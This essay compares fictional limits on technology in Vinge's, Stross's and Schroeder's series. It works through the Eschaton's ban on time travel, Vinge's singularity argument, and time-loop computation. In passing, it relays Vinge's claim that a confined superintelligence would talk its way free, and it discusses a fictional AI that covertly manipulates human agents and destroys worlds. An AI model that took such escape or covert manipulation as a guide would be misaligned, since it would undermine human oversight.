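# Technology ceilings in science fiction: Stross's Eschaton, Schroeder's Virga and Vinge's Zones of Thought

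## Why did these authors put a limit on technology?

A technology ceiling is a limit on what machines or minds can do in a particular place. In fiction, the limit may be enforced by a device, by physical law or by a guardian, which is an agent far more powerful than humans. Vernor Vinge's Zones of Thought, Charles Stross's Eschaton novels and Karl Schroeder's Virga are three science fiction series with settings built around such limits. In all three, recognisable humans live far in the future in a universe that also contains superintelligences, which are minds that far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. The limits make both the humans' way of life and the novels' plots possible.

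Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, was the first of the three to write about such a limit. His story "The Blabber" appeared in the Winter 1988 volume of *New Destinies*, a magazine in paperback form. Three novels followed: *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) and *The Children of the Sky* (2011). Their galaxy is divided into regions called Zones, and according to the Publishers Weekly review of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the physics of each region allows different machines and different minds. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing can travel faster than light and machines can't become more intelligent than humans. Farther out is the Beyond, which allows faster-than-light travel and more intelligent machines, and then the Transcend, home to superintelligences that Vinge calls Powers.

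Stross's series has two novels, *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Iron Sunrise* (2004). It is named after the Eschaton, a superintelligence that Publishers Weekly's reviewer of *Singularity Sky* described as a time-travelling being, descended from humanity, that essentially rules the universe. The Eschaton scatters humanity among the stars, into colonies that the publisher, Penguin Random House, describes as spread over three thousand years of time and a thousand parsecs (about 3,300 light years) of space. It then rules them loosely, forbidding time travel and little else.

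Schroeder's series has five novels: *Sun of Suns* (2006), *Queen of Candesce* (2007), *Pirate Sun* (2008), *The Sunless Countries* (2009) and *Ashes of Candesce* (2012). Virga is an enormous balloon of air in space, and its people live in free fall around artificial suns. The central sun, Candesce, generates a suppression field that stops advanced technology from working. Outside the balloon, a self-evolving technological order called Artificial Nature dominates the galaxy.

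### The singularity

Vinge and Stross were both reacting to the idea of a technological singularity. Vinge gave the best-known account of it in a talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in Westlake, Ohio, in March 1993. NASA printed the talk in the proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993). Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

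Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might do so together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge thought the first three depended on steady progress in computer hardware. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

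The argument for a sudden break is based on speed. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would outpace humans in the same way. It could also use that speed to design an even smarter mind, which would design its own successor in less time.

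Vinge credited the core of this argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention humans would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge did not think this condition would be met. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

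The technological singularity is Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans. When Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, asked him what the word meant, he said things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the term "essential singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary, accelerating progress. For Vinge, superhuman intellect is the essence of the singularity, and without it people would only get a glut of technical riches.

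How unknowable a superhuman mind would be depends on its kind. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. He imagined that strongly superhuman minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves and change size to fit the problem. A novelist can probably write a fast thinker, but it is much less clear how to write a character who has no fixed self.

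Vinge allowed that none of this might happen. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against thinking machines. Some researchers also conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off, and people would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up". He thought this would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress. The Slow Zone of his novels is more or less this future, except that the laws of physics, rather than a failure of engineering, prevent thinking machines.

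### The novelist's problem

Vinge saw the problem for fiction long before the NASA talk. He first used the word "singularity" in this sense on a conference panel in 1982. A year later he wrote a short piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling" at the subject in his list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he said that the singularity haunts a number of novelists because it rules out any realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. He added that an author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead "needs a nuclear war in between".

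By 1993 Vinge was describing "an opaque wall across the future". Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in specific detail what technology may do, were the first to hit it. If Vinge was right, superhuman minds are only a few decades away and will arrive long before starships and interstellar empires. Whoever runs those empires will therefore not be human, and neither the author nor the reader can follow what such beings want or do. Vinge regretted this. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke, who interviewed him for *Strange Horizons* in 2003, that he liked stories on a grand scale, but that the subjects he most wanted now looked like events of a post-human era, which was a problem "since the present-day audience and I are not post-human".

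Writing about aliens doesn't avoid the problem. Vinge told Blaschke that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not gone through its own singularity, and that one that had would be even less intelligible. A space opera (an adventure story with starships and many worlds) therefore has to explain why a whole galaxy of species stayed comprehensible, which is much harder than explaining why one planet did.

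In the 1993 essay, Vinge dismissed the idea of a ban on thinking machines like the one in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a group that bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also doubted that locking the machine up would work, because a prisoner that thinks a million times faster than its jailers will find some "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. An author who accepts Vinge's argument can't have human governments hold technology back for thousands of years, and needs a limit that competition between humans cannot wear away.

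Vinge tried several ways around the singularity. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters sit it out in a stasis field and emerge into the world it left behind. He also mentioned to Blaschke the option of an enormous disaster that knocks everyone back to a lower level of technology. His solution for space opera was the Zones, which he called a "gimmick" that provides "a very tunable restriction on progress". A disaster sets one level of technology for everybody, but the Zones let Vinge put medieval villages, starships and gods in a single novel, as long as each is in a zone that allows it.

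About a quarter of Vinge's manuscript file for *A Fire Upon the Deep* consisted of hidden notes to himself. Regehr, in *A Fire Upon The Deep*, counted about 1,500 of them in the published annotated edition, many too terse to understand. Vinge recalled in the introduction (*Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*) that when he wrote "The Blabber" over the Christmas break of 1987–88, he had worked out most of the Zones but did not yet know the details of the novel. He also wrote that one character, Pham, gave him "a direct witness" to the Slow Zone and to the nature of the Powers, which let him include a superintelligence without narrating from inside it. The novel's opening shows how hard that narration would be. As matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* points out, the narrator begins by admitting defeat: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails."

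Readers need not believe in the singularity to think the device worked. The 2011 review *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* expresses little liking for the idea but still credits it with brilliant books, arguing that it constrained and freed Vinge as the sonnet form does a poet.

### What Stross wanted

Stross treated the same wall less reverently. In an online discussion in autumn 2003, Lebkowsky (2003), *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, the novelist Cory Doctorow asked him how he described the novel to people. Stross answered that it was a critique of conservatism, by which he meant a kind that he associated with the philosopher Leo Strauss and that denies human beings are of equal worth. The New Republic, the repressive colony at the centre of the novel, embodies it. Stross also wanted to write a space opera and criticise the genre, so he gave the New Republic a naval campaign modelled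 on the Russian Baltic Fleet's disastrous voyage to Tsushima in 1904–05.

Stross lists the Eschaton among "a few other random factors" and gives it two purposes. It lets him do "a tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity", which he saw as an obstacle for any writer of space opera. It also reconciles faster-than-light travel with relativity's requirement that nobody violate causality.

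The second reason for a limit comes from physics. A causality violation is an effect that comes before its cause, as when a message reaches its sender's past. In relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about the order of two events if the events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in the time between them. A ship that travels faster than light can therefore, on a suitable round trip, get home before it left. A novelist who wants both relativity and faster-than-light ships has to explain why people don't routinely travel into their own past. Stross explains that something very powerful would stop them.

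Stross did not claim that this was likely. When another participant asked how plausible his futures were, he answered "not very" for *Singularity Sky*. He had two objections to its plausibility, its dependence on a powerful force that holds the universe together for the benefit of humans and its use of faster-than-light travel. The Eschaton is therefore not his guess about what a superintelligence would do. He started with the fleet and the politics, then devised a being that would permit them. He considered *Accelerando*, his book about the singularity itself, more rigorous because it starts much closer to the present.

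Stross also doubted that the singularity was the only reason novelists struggle to imagine the future. He suggested that even someone who believes artificial intelligence is impossible would be lost if asked to extrapolate twenty years ahead. A computer scientist of 1960 could understand how a mobile phone works and still not foresee its effect on social life. This seems right, and it weakens Vinge's claim a little, but the problem Vinge describes is larger. A writer who fails to foresee the phone can still write a novel about people, even if it ends up quaint, while on Vinge's account there are no people left to write about after the singularity.

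### Three kinds of limit

Vinge told Blaschke that readers of hard science fiction can often spot what the author has added to keep the background intelligible. Superhuman minds have not arrived yet, or something forcibly keeps them out of the story or constrains them, "so you can still have a story about human-size characters". Stross, Schroeder and Vinge each use a quite different device.

The Eschaton's limit is a rule backed by threats, so it works only on people who know about it and believe the threat. The physics of the novels allows travel into the past, and the plot of *Singularity Sky* depends on a fleet that plans to try it. According to Kara.Reviews' review of the novel, the Eschaton has been known to respond with planet-wrecking force, which is why two human agents try to head the fleet off.

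In Virga, Candesce's device produces a suppression field that makes forbidden machines fail, whether or not anyone understands or fears it. But the device has a limited range and can break, and whoever controls it could in principle turn it off.

In the Zones of Thought the limit is a law of nature. Antigravity, faster-than-light travel and human-equivalent AI are available in the Beyond, but *A Finite Future* (2011) stresses that they physically cannot work in the Slow Zone. The people of *A Deepness in the Sky* have never left the Slow Zone and assume the whole universe works this way. The limit may not be natural in origin, since characters in *A Fire Upon the Deep* suspect that superhuman beings divided up the galaxy on purpose, though they don't know why. This makes no practical difference to anyone inside a Zone, because they can't get past the limit by risking a punishment or finding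 a way to switch it off.

The device in Virga and the law of nature in the Zones of Thought limit technology in general, while the Eschaton bans only one use of it. People may build faster-than-light starships as long as nobody uses them to violate causality. The *Strange Horizons* reviewer of *Singularity Sky* lists gravity control, nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) and artificial intelligence among the technologies in the book. The New Republic sends a fleet to fight visitors called the Festival, who defend themselves with AIs that badly outmatch it. The New Republic is backward because it chose to reject all but the most basic technology, whereas people in Virga and the Slow Zone have no such choice.

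Stross gets round the singularity without capping anyone's intelligence. In his novels it has already happened, and the Eschaton, the mind that came out of it, could run human affairs but mostly declines to. This can be called minimal-rule guardianship: the guardian enforces one or a few prohibitions and otherwise does not govern. Human-sized stories survive in Stross's universe because a superintelligence allows them, and not, as in Vinge's Slow Zone, because superintelligence is impossible.

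## What does the Eschaton forbid, and how does it enforce the rule?

The Libertarian Futurist Society describes the Eschaton as a godlike AI that first became self-aware on Earth. Reviewers of *Singularity Sky* put this between the middle and the end of the twenty-first century, and the Strange Horizons reviewer adds that it happened too fast for humanity to notice. The Eschaton then made nine-tenths of Earth's people vanish overnight. The population had recently passed ten billion, so about nine billion people disappeared.

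Those left behind found a short message from the Eschaton on their computer networks and on monuments around the inner solar system, but it did not explain where the others had gone. Economies and governments collapsed. After a period of chaos, the survivors found they could do without them, according to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018), because the first phase of the singularity had produced cornucopia machines, which can build almost any object out of raw matter. About a century later, Earth launched its first faster-than-light ships. The crew of one reached Barnard's Star, six light years away, and found out what had happened to the missing people.

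### Nine billion colonists

The Eschaton had moved them to other planets through wormholes, tunnels that join distant points in space. A reviewer signing as Markus (2008) calls them involuntary colonists and notes that the Eschaton grouped them by several criteria. It also gave them terraformed worlds (planets engineered to suit human life), robot factories and cornucopia machines. They had the means to live well, and where a colony later sank into barbarism or constant war, Fourmilab mostly blames bad ideas.

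The wormholes also sent people back in time, by one year for every light year of distance. Colonists bound for Barnard's Star came out six years before they left, so a ship that arrived from Earth a century after the disappearance would have found a settlement about 106 years old. More distant colonies have longer histories. The rate fits Penguin Random House's description, which gives figures of a thousand parsecs and three thousand years, so the most distant colonies have had about three thousand years to develop.

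The Eschaton sent people back one year for each light year they travelled, which was as far as it could send them without letting news from them reach Earth before they left. Settlers on a colony a thousand light years away, for example, arrived a thousand years before they left. If they radioed home on their first day, the signal would take a thousand years to reach Earth and arrive at the moment they vanished. With a larger shift, it could have arrived while they were still living on Earth.

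Faster-than-light ships undermine this arrangement. If the same colony built one after five hundred years and flew it to Earth, the crew would arrive about five hundred years before the Eschaton emerged, among their own ancestors. Their route, from Earth through the wormhole and back to an earlier Earth, is a closed timelike curve, a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. A colony could therefore break the Eschaton's rule just by going home too soon, and the most distant ones have had thousands of years to do it. This may be why the Eschaton put a copy of its message on every colony world.

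### The message

The message is only a few lines long, and it opens with the Eschaton denying that it is the reader's god. A being that can move nine billion people between the stars in a night might expect worship, but the Eschaton rejects it in advance. It also gives up a useful source of authority, because people who obey a god usually think the god is right, and often that it cares about them. The Eschaton claims neither, so its power is the only reason to obey. Stross then has it phrase its rule like one of the Ten Commandments, presumably as a joke.

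The Eschaton next says that it is descended from humans and exists in their future. It calls itself a descendant because it grew out of human computers. The meaning of the claim about the future depends on who is reading. People on Earth found the message after the Eschaton had emerged, so for them the claim can only mean that it also exists at later dates. For the colonists the claim was literally true, since settlers a thousand light years out were reading a monument whose maker would not exist for nearly a thousand years.

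Then comes the rule: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone."

The rule bans a result, not the technology that could produce it. People may own faster-than-light drives and use causal channels, which Fourmilab describes as pairs of entangled particles that let two parties talk instantly over any distance, once a slower-than-light ship has delivered the particles. (Real entangled particles cannot carry a message.) Only a successful attempt breaks the rule as written, but enforcement is stricter. The Strange Horizons reviewer reports that the Eschaton promptly obliterated any planetary civilisation that even experimented with travel into the past.

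The words "historic light cone" appear to narrow the ban, but nobody could safely rely on the exception. The Eschaton's historic light cone is every past event from which light could have reached it, and so everything in the past that could have affected it. Suppose somebody changes history three thousand light years from Earth, a thousand years before the Eschaton emerged. Light from there would arrive two thousand years too late to influence its emergence. But the Eschaton would still exist when the light arrived, and a being that expects to last a very long time can count almost everything humans do as part of its own history.

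The message ends with a threat of unspecified punishment, so a government considering time travel can't work out whether the gain would be worth it. Neither the government nor its neighbours know who else will suffer.

### From fear to supernovae

For everyday enforcement, the Eschaton can rely on those frightened neighbours. The United Nations on Earth polices the rule on other worlds. *Singularity Sky by Charles Stross* (What Mark Read, 2010) attributes this to enlightened self-interest, since the UN's members fear being caught in whatever the Eschaton does to an offender.

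The UN is an unlikely police force, since only 900 of Earth's 15,000 political communities belong to it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, took over what remained of the organisation after the collapse. In a passage that Kara.Reviews quotes, Martin Springfield, an engineer from Earth, explains that the UN isn't a government and has no foreign policy. It runs vaccination programmes, signs trade agreements with other worlds and acts as the insurer of last resort in major disasters.

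The UN's right to inspect other worlds' warships comes from trade. According to Fourmilab's earlier review of *Singularity Sky*, worlds that buy technology from Earth accept terms that let a UN inspector check how they use it. The Eschaton gets an inspection service that it doesn't have to pay or appoint. But the inspections don't cover worlds that buy nothing from Earth, because those worlds haven't agreed to them. The arrangement also depends on collective punishment. If the Eschaton killed only the people who broke the rule, Earth would have much less reason to care what a distant empire did with its engines.

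The Eschaton also works through human agents, whom it contacts under the name Herman. One of them, Springfield, has worked for Herman as a paid sideline for ten years. Wednesday, the young heroine of *Iron Sunrise*, has known Herman since childhood as an invisible friend who speaks to her through her implants. Fourmilab describes the relationship as an exchange in which Herman gives her advice and help that she values highly, and occasionally asks for a favour. She realises only as she grows up that he is somehow connected with the Eschaton. One of his errands nearly gets her killed on a space station that everyone else is evacuating. Later, attackers who seem interested in the same errand come after her and kill her family.

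An agent can enter places that inspectors have no contractual right to see, and can sabotage what is there as well as report on it. If that fails, or if no agent is in place, the Eschaton uses weapons. Fourmilab lists the penalty for a misbehaving planet as relativistic impactors, which are objects that strike at a large fraction of the speed of light. At nine-tenths of that speed, each kilogram hits with the energy of about 28 megatons of TNT, so the projectile needn't be large.

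The Eschaton's heaviest penalty is an artificial supernova, which sterilises the whole interstellar neighbourhood. It uses this when the offence might spread. The radiation travels at the speed of light, so people on a planet five light years away could have almost five years to evacuate if a faster ship brought them the news, but they would still lose their world because of something their neighbours did. The Eschaton isn't the only one able to blow up a star, since somebody else destroys the sun of the planet Moscow in *Iron Sunrise*.

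None of the reviewers mentions a measure between covert interference and the death of a planet, such as a fine, an arrest or a blockade. Kara.Reviews calls the force excessive, and Fourmilab compares the Eschaton's remorse to what a baker feels about yeast. The force is excessive as punishment but makes more sense as prevention, because killing everybody who knows how to build a time machine also removes the knowledge. Even so, it also kills the people on the planet who have no such knowledge.

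### The voyage of the New Republic's fleet

*Singularity Sky* follows one attempt to break the rule from beginning to end. The Festival, a spacefaring civilisation of uploaded minds, arrives at Rochard's World, a colony of the New Republic, and upends life there. A small naval force challenges the Festival and loses. The New Republic's capital, New Prague, is forty light years away, and by the time the government can assemble a battle fleet, the Festival will have had plenty of time to settle in.

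The admirals plan to arrive earlier by taking the fleet about four thousand years into the future and then looping back into the past. Accounts differ on how far back. According to What Mark Read, the fleet is trying to reach the colony before the Festival does. According to Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity! Singularity Sky by Charles Stross*, it is aiming for a time before the Festival is ready to fight. Either way, the fleet would interfere with the events that caused it to sail.

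Commentators also disagree about whether this would have brought down the Eschaton's punishment. Glenn (2021), in *Best 2003 Adventures (3)*, is certain that it would have meant devastation for the New Republic. Fourmilab thinks the mission is at the very edge of what the Eschaton prohibits. Markus distinguishes local from global violations of causality, and says the fleet intends only a local one, while the Eschaton reacts harshly to global ones. If he is right, the admirals may have thought they had found a loophole. The best evidence against the loophole is that the Eschaton sends somebody to stop them, although it may just have been taking no chances.

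Two people from Earth are already in New Prague. Rachel Mansour is working under cover for the UN's Committee on Multilateral Interstellar Disarmament to find out whether the New Republic is planning a violation. She fears that the Eschaton would respond so violently that people would have to evacuate many settled worlds. The Admiralty has hired Springfield to upgrade the fleet's engines, so Mansour recruits him to watch for signs of such a plan. She does not know that he also works for Herman.

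Mansour then drops her cover and joins the flagship, the *Lord Vanek*, as a diplomatic observer. Springfield stays aboard to finish his work on the drive. The voyage soon goes badly, and the fleet mistakenly attacks another state's civilian ships, much as the Russian fleet did on its way to Tsushima. The fleet's nominal commander, Admiral Kurtz, has dementia after two strokes and believes that he is pregnant with an elephant. The fan-written wiki TV Tropes traces this delusion to the Prussian field marshal Blücher. Kurtz's condition makes him hard to deter. The threat on the monuments has frightened Earth, which has done nothing wrong, but has not stopped the people who are about to break the rule.

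Herman tells Springfield to sabotage the plan just enough to make it look unworkable. Springfield puts an error of sixteen microseconds into the code that runs the drive. The admirals must not learn that an enemy has tampered with their engines, because they could then fix them and try again. If the manoeuvre merely fails to deliver what they hoped for, they may decide that time travel is no use to a navy.

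Vassily Muller, a young secret policeman, has Springfield arrested as a spy, and the officers stage a fake court-martial to trick Mansour into revealing herself. She knocks out everyone in the room, frees Springfield and escapes with him in a lifeboat that her cornucopia machine built.

The fleet makes its four-thousand-year jump but still reaches Rochard's World slightly late, so it does not violate causality and no star explodes. It meets two of the Festival's automated warships, whose self-replicating machines eat the New Republic's vessels, though the senior officers escape.

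The Eschaton succeeds with very little effort. A few lines of bad code achieve what a supernova would have, and people on the surrounding worlds never learn how close they came to losing their homes. The fleet's crews are not protected, and Springfield has taken away the one advantage they were counting on. Losing it probably made no difference to the battle, since Black Gate judges the technological gap between the two sides to be far wider than the one at Tsushima.

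The case doesn't prove much about how well the method would work against a capable opponent. A navy with a sane admiral, and engineers who checked the contractor's work, might have caught the error. Stross also needed this fleet to fail. In a discussion that Lebkowsky opened in 2003, he said an early draft had no Festival in it, so he came up with the doomed expedition before its enemy.

### Does the Eschaton otherwise leave people alone?

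The usual summary of the Eschaton is that it has one rule and otherwise leaves humans alone, which is accurate about how they govern themselves. It doesn't object to the New Republic's aristocracy and secret police, or to people on Earth living without a government.

The resettlement was the largest act of interference in human history, and it was not a punishment for breaking the rule. The Eschaton took nine billion people from their homes and left the remaining billion in an economic collapse. By sorting the colonists, it also influenced the societies they built. Markus describes the New Republic's founders as opponents of technology from the former Eastern bloc. The Eschaton may never have given the New Republic an order, but it put many such people on one planet, and it is not surprising that they built a state that rejects technology.

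The agents are harder to classify. Springfield's sabotage clearly serves the ban. Wednesday's errands probably do too, because according to Fourmilab, whoever destroyed Moscow's star quite likely used technology that the Eschaton would punish. A defender could argue that enforcing the rule requires all this, but the Eschaton cultivated Wednesday from childhood, long before she could have understood what she was helping with. To find and prevent violations early, it has to watch people who have done nothing, and sometimes use them. Penguin Random House's blurb for *Singularity Sky* describes the Eschaton as watching over everything with "very definite ideas about the outcome", which suggests that it does not leave people alone.

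A farmer on a planet near an offender can also lose her world, even if she has never heard of a closed timelike curve. Obeying the rule does not protect her, because the danger comes from other people breaking it. The only protection is to police the neighbours, as Earth does. The prohibition therefore leads to a good deal of government, in the form of inspectors, export terms and spies, most of which the Eschaton leaves humans to organise.

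So the Eschaton is a minimal-rule guardian in the sense that it has very few laws. The term fits its conduct less well.

### The Eschaton's own time travel

The Eschaton uses the time travel it forbids to others. Time travel was also involved in its origin, when computers on Earth were nearing the point where they could outthink humans by sending information into their own past along closed timelike curves. Black Gate describes it as an entity from the distant future that reached back in time to scatter humanity.

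The colonies themselves are further evidence. The settlers were shifted back exactly one year for each light year they travelled, so every observer, however fast they are moving, would agree that each group arrived before it left. Strictly speaking, the effect came before its cause, though by the narrowest possible margin. The monuments are a plainer example, because the Eschaton put them up on the distant worlds centuries before it existed.

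The rule therefore gives the Eschaton a monopoly on changing the past in ways that could affect its own history, because such a change by anyone else could prevent it from ever existing. The Eschaton doesn't object to changing the past as such, and has rearranged a great deal of it.

The Eschaton's command of time has limits. According to TV Tropes, it doesn't perceive time in a straight line, and weapons that attack causality give it serious trouble. In *Iron Sunrise*, it faces the ReMastered, a totalitarian movement that wants to replace it with a god of its own. The Eschaton should remember how that conflict ends, but it has no memories of the ReMastered from the future, which worries it.

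## Why would a superintelligence ban time travel and nothing else?

In relativity, faster-than-light travel and time travel are hard to separate. Stephen Hawking pointed out in *Chronology protection conjecture* (1992) that anyone who can do one can do the other.

### A reply that arrives before the question

An example with faster-than-light signals shows why. Suppose a ship leaves Earth at 0.8 of the speed of light, and both sides start their clocks at day 0. To an observer, a clock moving past at a fraction v of the speed of light runs slow by a factor of √(1 − v²), which for this ship is √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6. Suppose Earth and the ship also each have a transmitter whose signals arrive instantly, as measured by the sender.

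1. On day 300, Earth sends a question. By Earth's reckoning, the ship is now 240 light days away (0.8 × 300).
2. The question arrives at once. The ship's clock has been running at 0.6 of the normal rate, so it reads day 180 (0.6 × 300).
3. The crew answer immediately. Relativity lets them treat their ship as standing still and Earth as moving away at 0.8 of the speed of light. By their reckoning Earth's clock is the slow one, and at this moment it reads day 108 (0.6 × 180).
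4. The answer is instantaneous by the ship's reckoning, so it reaches Earth on day 108. That is 192 days before Earth sent the question.

Steps 2 and 3 are consistent, even though each side correctly finds that the other's clock is slow, because the two sides disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. The ship's day 180 coincides with Earth's day 300 according to Earth, but with Earth's day 108 according to the ship. This disagreement causes no problems as long as nothing travels faster than light. By radio, the answer would reach Earth on day 2,700.

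The answer can arrive before the question is sent even if the signals aren't instantaneous. In this example, they only have to travel at more than twice the speed of light. At ten times the speed of light, the answer would arrive around day 128. The lead also grows with distance. If the ship were a thousand light years away and receding at the same speed, its instant reply would arrive 800 years before the question was sent.

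An author could avoid all this by making every faster-than-light signal instantaneous in one special frame, such as Earth's. The ship's answer would then arrive on day 300, and nobody would learn anything early. But special relativity has no special frame, and Stross wanted to keep relativity. A 2014 review in Felix Online credits him with concluding that the only sensible arrangement was an artificial ban on tampering with causality.

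### Self-defence

In the example, Earth has 192 days to read the answer and decide not to ask the question. Somebody with a grudge could use the same gap to attack an enemy before that enemy existed. The Eschaton emerged on Earth in the twenty-first century, and Kara.Reviews gives the obvious reason for its rule, that time travel could threaten the Eschaton's existence.

The Eschaton probably bans time travel, but not bombs, because a time traveler could attack it before it became powerful. No human fleet could do much to it in the present. Earlier, though, it was presumably some computers in some buildings, and a saboteur who knew which ones mattered could have prevented its emergence by setting a fire. Growing more powerful protects it against most threats, but not against an attack on its past.

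Whether such an attack could succeed depends on whether physics allows paradoxes. *Closed timelike curves in PT-symmetric wormholes* (2025) describes the physicist Igor Novikov's self-consistency principle, under which the events in a time loop are always consistent, so nobody can kill an ancestor. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1991), in *Time Travel and Computing*, thought that some odd coincidence, perhaps a fault in the time machine, would always stop time travellers from preventing their own birth. If so, the Eschaton is safe, since its existence shows that nobody prevented it. Its policing might still matter, because its agents may be the reason such attempts fail. Springfield's error in the fleet's drive code, for example, is the kind of fault Moravec describes.

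The physicist David Deutsch gave a less reassuring answer in 1991. Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, explain his consistency condition, which is that whatever state enters a loop must come out unchanged. If f is what happens inside the loop, there must be an x for which f(x) = x. A device that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 has no such x, which is a simple version of the grandfather paradox. Deutsch's solution was to let x be a mixture of possibilities. If the input is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, flipping it leaves the mixture unchanged. In the same way, a time traveler who would kill their own grandfather is born with probability one half.

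The New Republic is in this position because it exists only thanks to the Eschaton, which put its founders on their planet. If the fleet prevented the Eschaton from emerging, neither the New Republic nor the fleet would exist, so nothing would stop the Eschaton from emerging. On Deutsch's account, history is consistent if the Eschaton emerges with probability one half. If the Eschaton cares about its survival, it would try hard to avoid those odds.

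Hawking noted that people who warp spacetime into a time machine can't use it to visit a time before the warping began. This limit would help the Eschaton, because if nobody built a time machine before it emerged, nobody could reach its birth that way. But the Eschaton's own wormholes had already opened a way around the limit, through the distant colonies.

### A computer with a time loop

The second motive is that time loops would make computers far more powerful, and a powerful enough computer could become a rival to the Eschaton. The Eschaton has good reason to take this possibility seriously, because such loops played a part in its own origin.

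A simple way to compute with time travel is to run a very long calculation and send the answer back to the moment before it started. Aaronson and Watrous reject this because it doesn't deal with the paradox that arises if somebody receives the answer and then changes the question. It also seems odd to call a calculation of 10<sup>1000</sup> years feasible because the result arrives early, since somebody still has to run it. They count only work that the computer can finish quickly, and get the speed-up from Deutsch's condition instead.

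Suppose a machine has to find the number that opens a lock. It takes in a number and tests it. If the number works, it comes out unchanged. Otherwise the machine adds one, going back to zero after the largest number. A time loop then carries the output back to become the input. If 4,711 goes in and is wrong, 4,712 comes out, but the loop requires the same number at both ends, so this history is impossible. A probabilistic mixture that includes wrong numbers is also inconsistent, because each pass moves the probability on a wrong number to the next number, until it reaches the right one. In the only consistent history, the right number is there from the beginning, so the machine makes a single test, however many numbers there were to try.

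Aaronson and Watrous proved that a computer with a closed timelike curve could quickly solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. One example is whether White can force a win from a given position on a Go board of any size, within as many moves as the board has points. An ordinary computer can check every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory, but on a large board this would take far too long to be practical. This kind of problem seems harder than the lock, where anyone can check a proposed answer by trying it, because a winning strategy has to deal with every reply the opponent might make.

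The proof uses a loop that carries a snapshot of the long calculation and one extra bit for the answer. Each pass through the loop advances the snapshot by one step. If the snapshot shows the end of the calculation, the machine writes the result into the extra bit and goes back to the first step. The only mixture this process leaves unchanged contains every snapshot in equal shares, all with the correct answer attached. The user can therefore read the answer from any snapshot, even though the machine has performed only one step.

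"Exactly" also means that the loop can't solve problems outside PSPACE. An ordinary computer with the same amount of memory could find the consistent state by running the loop's circuit repeatedly until the states started to repeat, so the loop only saves time. Aaronson and Watrous found that the same limit applies to quantum computers, which would be no more powerful with a time loop than ordinary computers with one.

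A rival would need only a simple machine inside the loop, because the proof requires just a circuit that can perform one step of a calculation and advance a counter. For search problems like the lock, a loop that sends back a single bit is enough. A small laboratory device could therefore matter as much as a fleet, which may be why the Eschaton destroys civilisations that merely experiment with time travel.

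The ability to solve PSPACE problems would not by itself make a machine superintelligent, because somebody would still have to choose the questions. The result also assumes that nature obeys Deutsch's condition. But Moravec observed that a time loop could find the best arrangement of logic gates for a task, or the fastest program, and that these solutions could make the machines themselves more powerful. That would be a short cut to Good's intelligence explosion.

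The second motive also helps explain why the Eschaton tolerates ordinary artificial intelligence, including the Festival's. Without a time loop, even a very clever mind may be unable to catch up with a mind that has one.

### When physics does the forbidding

The universe might not need an Eschaton to prevent time travel. Hawking joked that there seemed to be a "chronology protection agency" that makes the universe safe for historians, but his chronology protection conjecture is that "the laws of physics do not allow the appearance of closed timelike curves".

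Hawking argued for it in two stages. First, he showed that nobody can create closed timelike curves in a limited region of space if the energy density there is never negative. Quantum theory allows negative energy in places, so he needed a second argument. Even empty space has quantum fluctuations. As spacetime gets close to forming a loop, these fluctuations can travel round it and return to almost the moment they left, and so build up. He calculated that their energy would become very large. Since energy bends spacetime, he expected this to prevent the loop from closing.

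The physicists Sung-Won Kim and Kip Thorne had studied the same build-up in one model of a time machine, but argued that quantum gravity would cut it off while its effect was still too small to measure. Hawking replied that the cut-off would come much later than they thought, when the disturbance would be violent enough to stop anyone from getting through. He admitted that the question was difficult to settle without a proper theory of quantum gravity.

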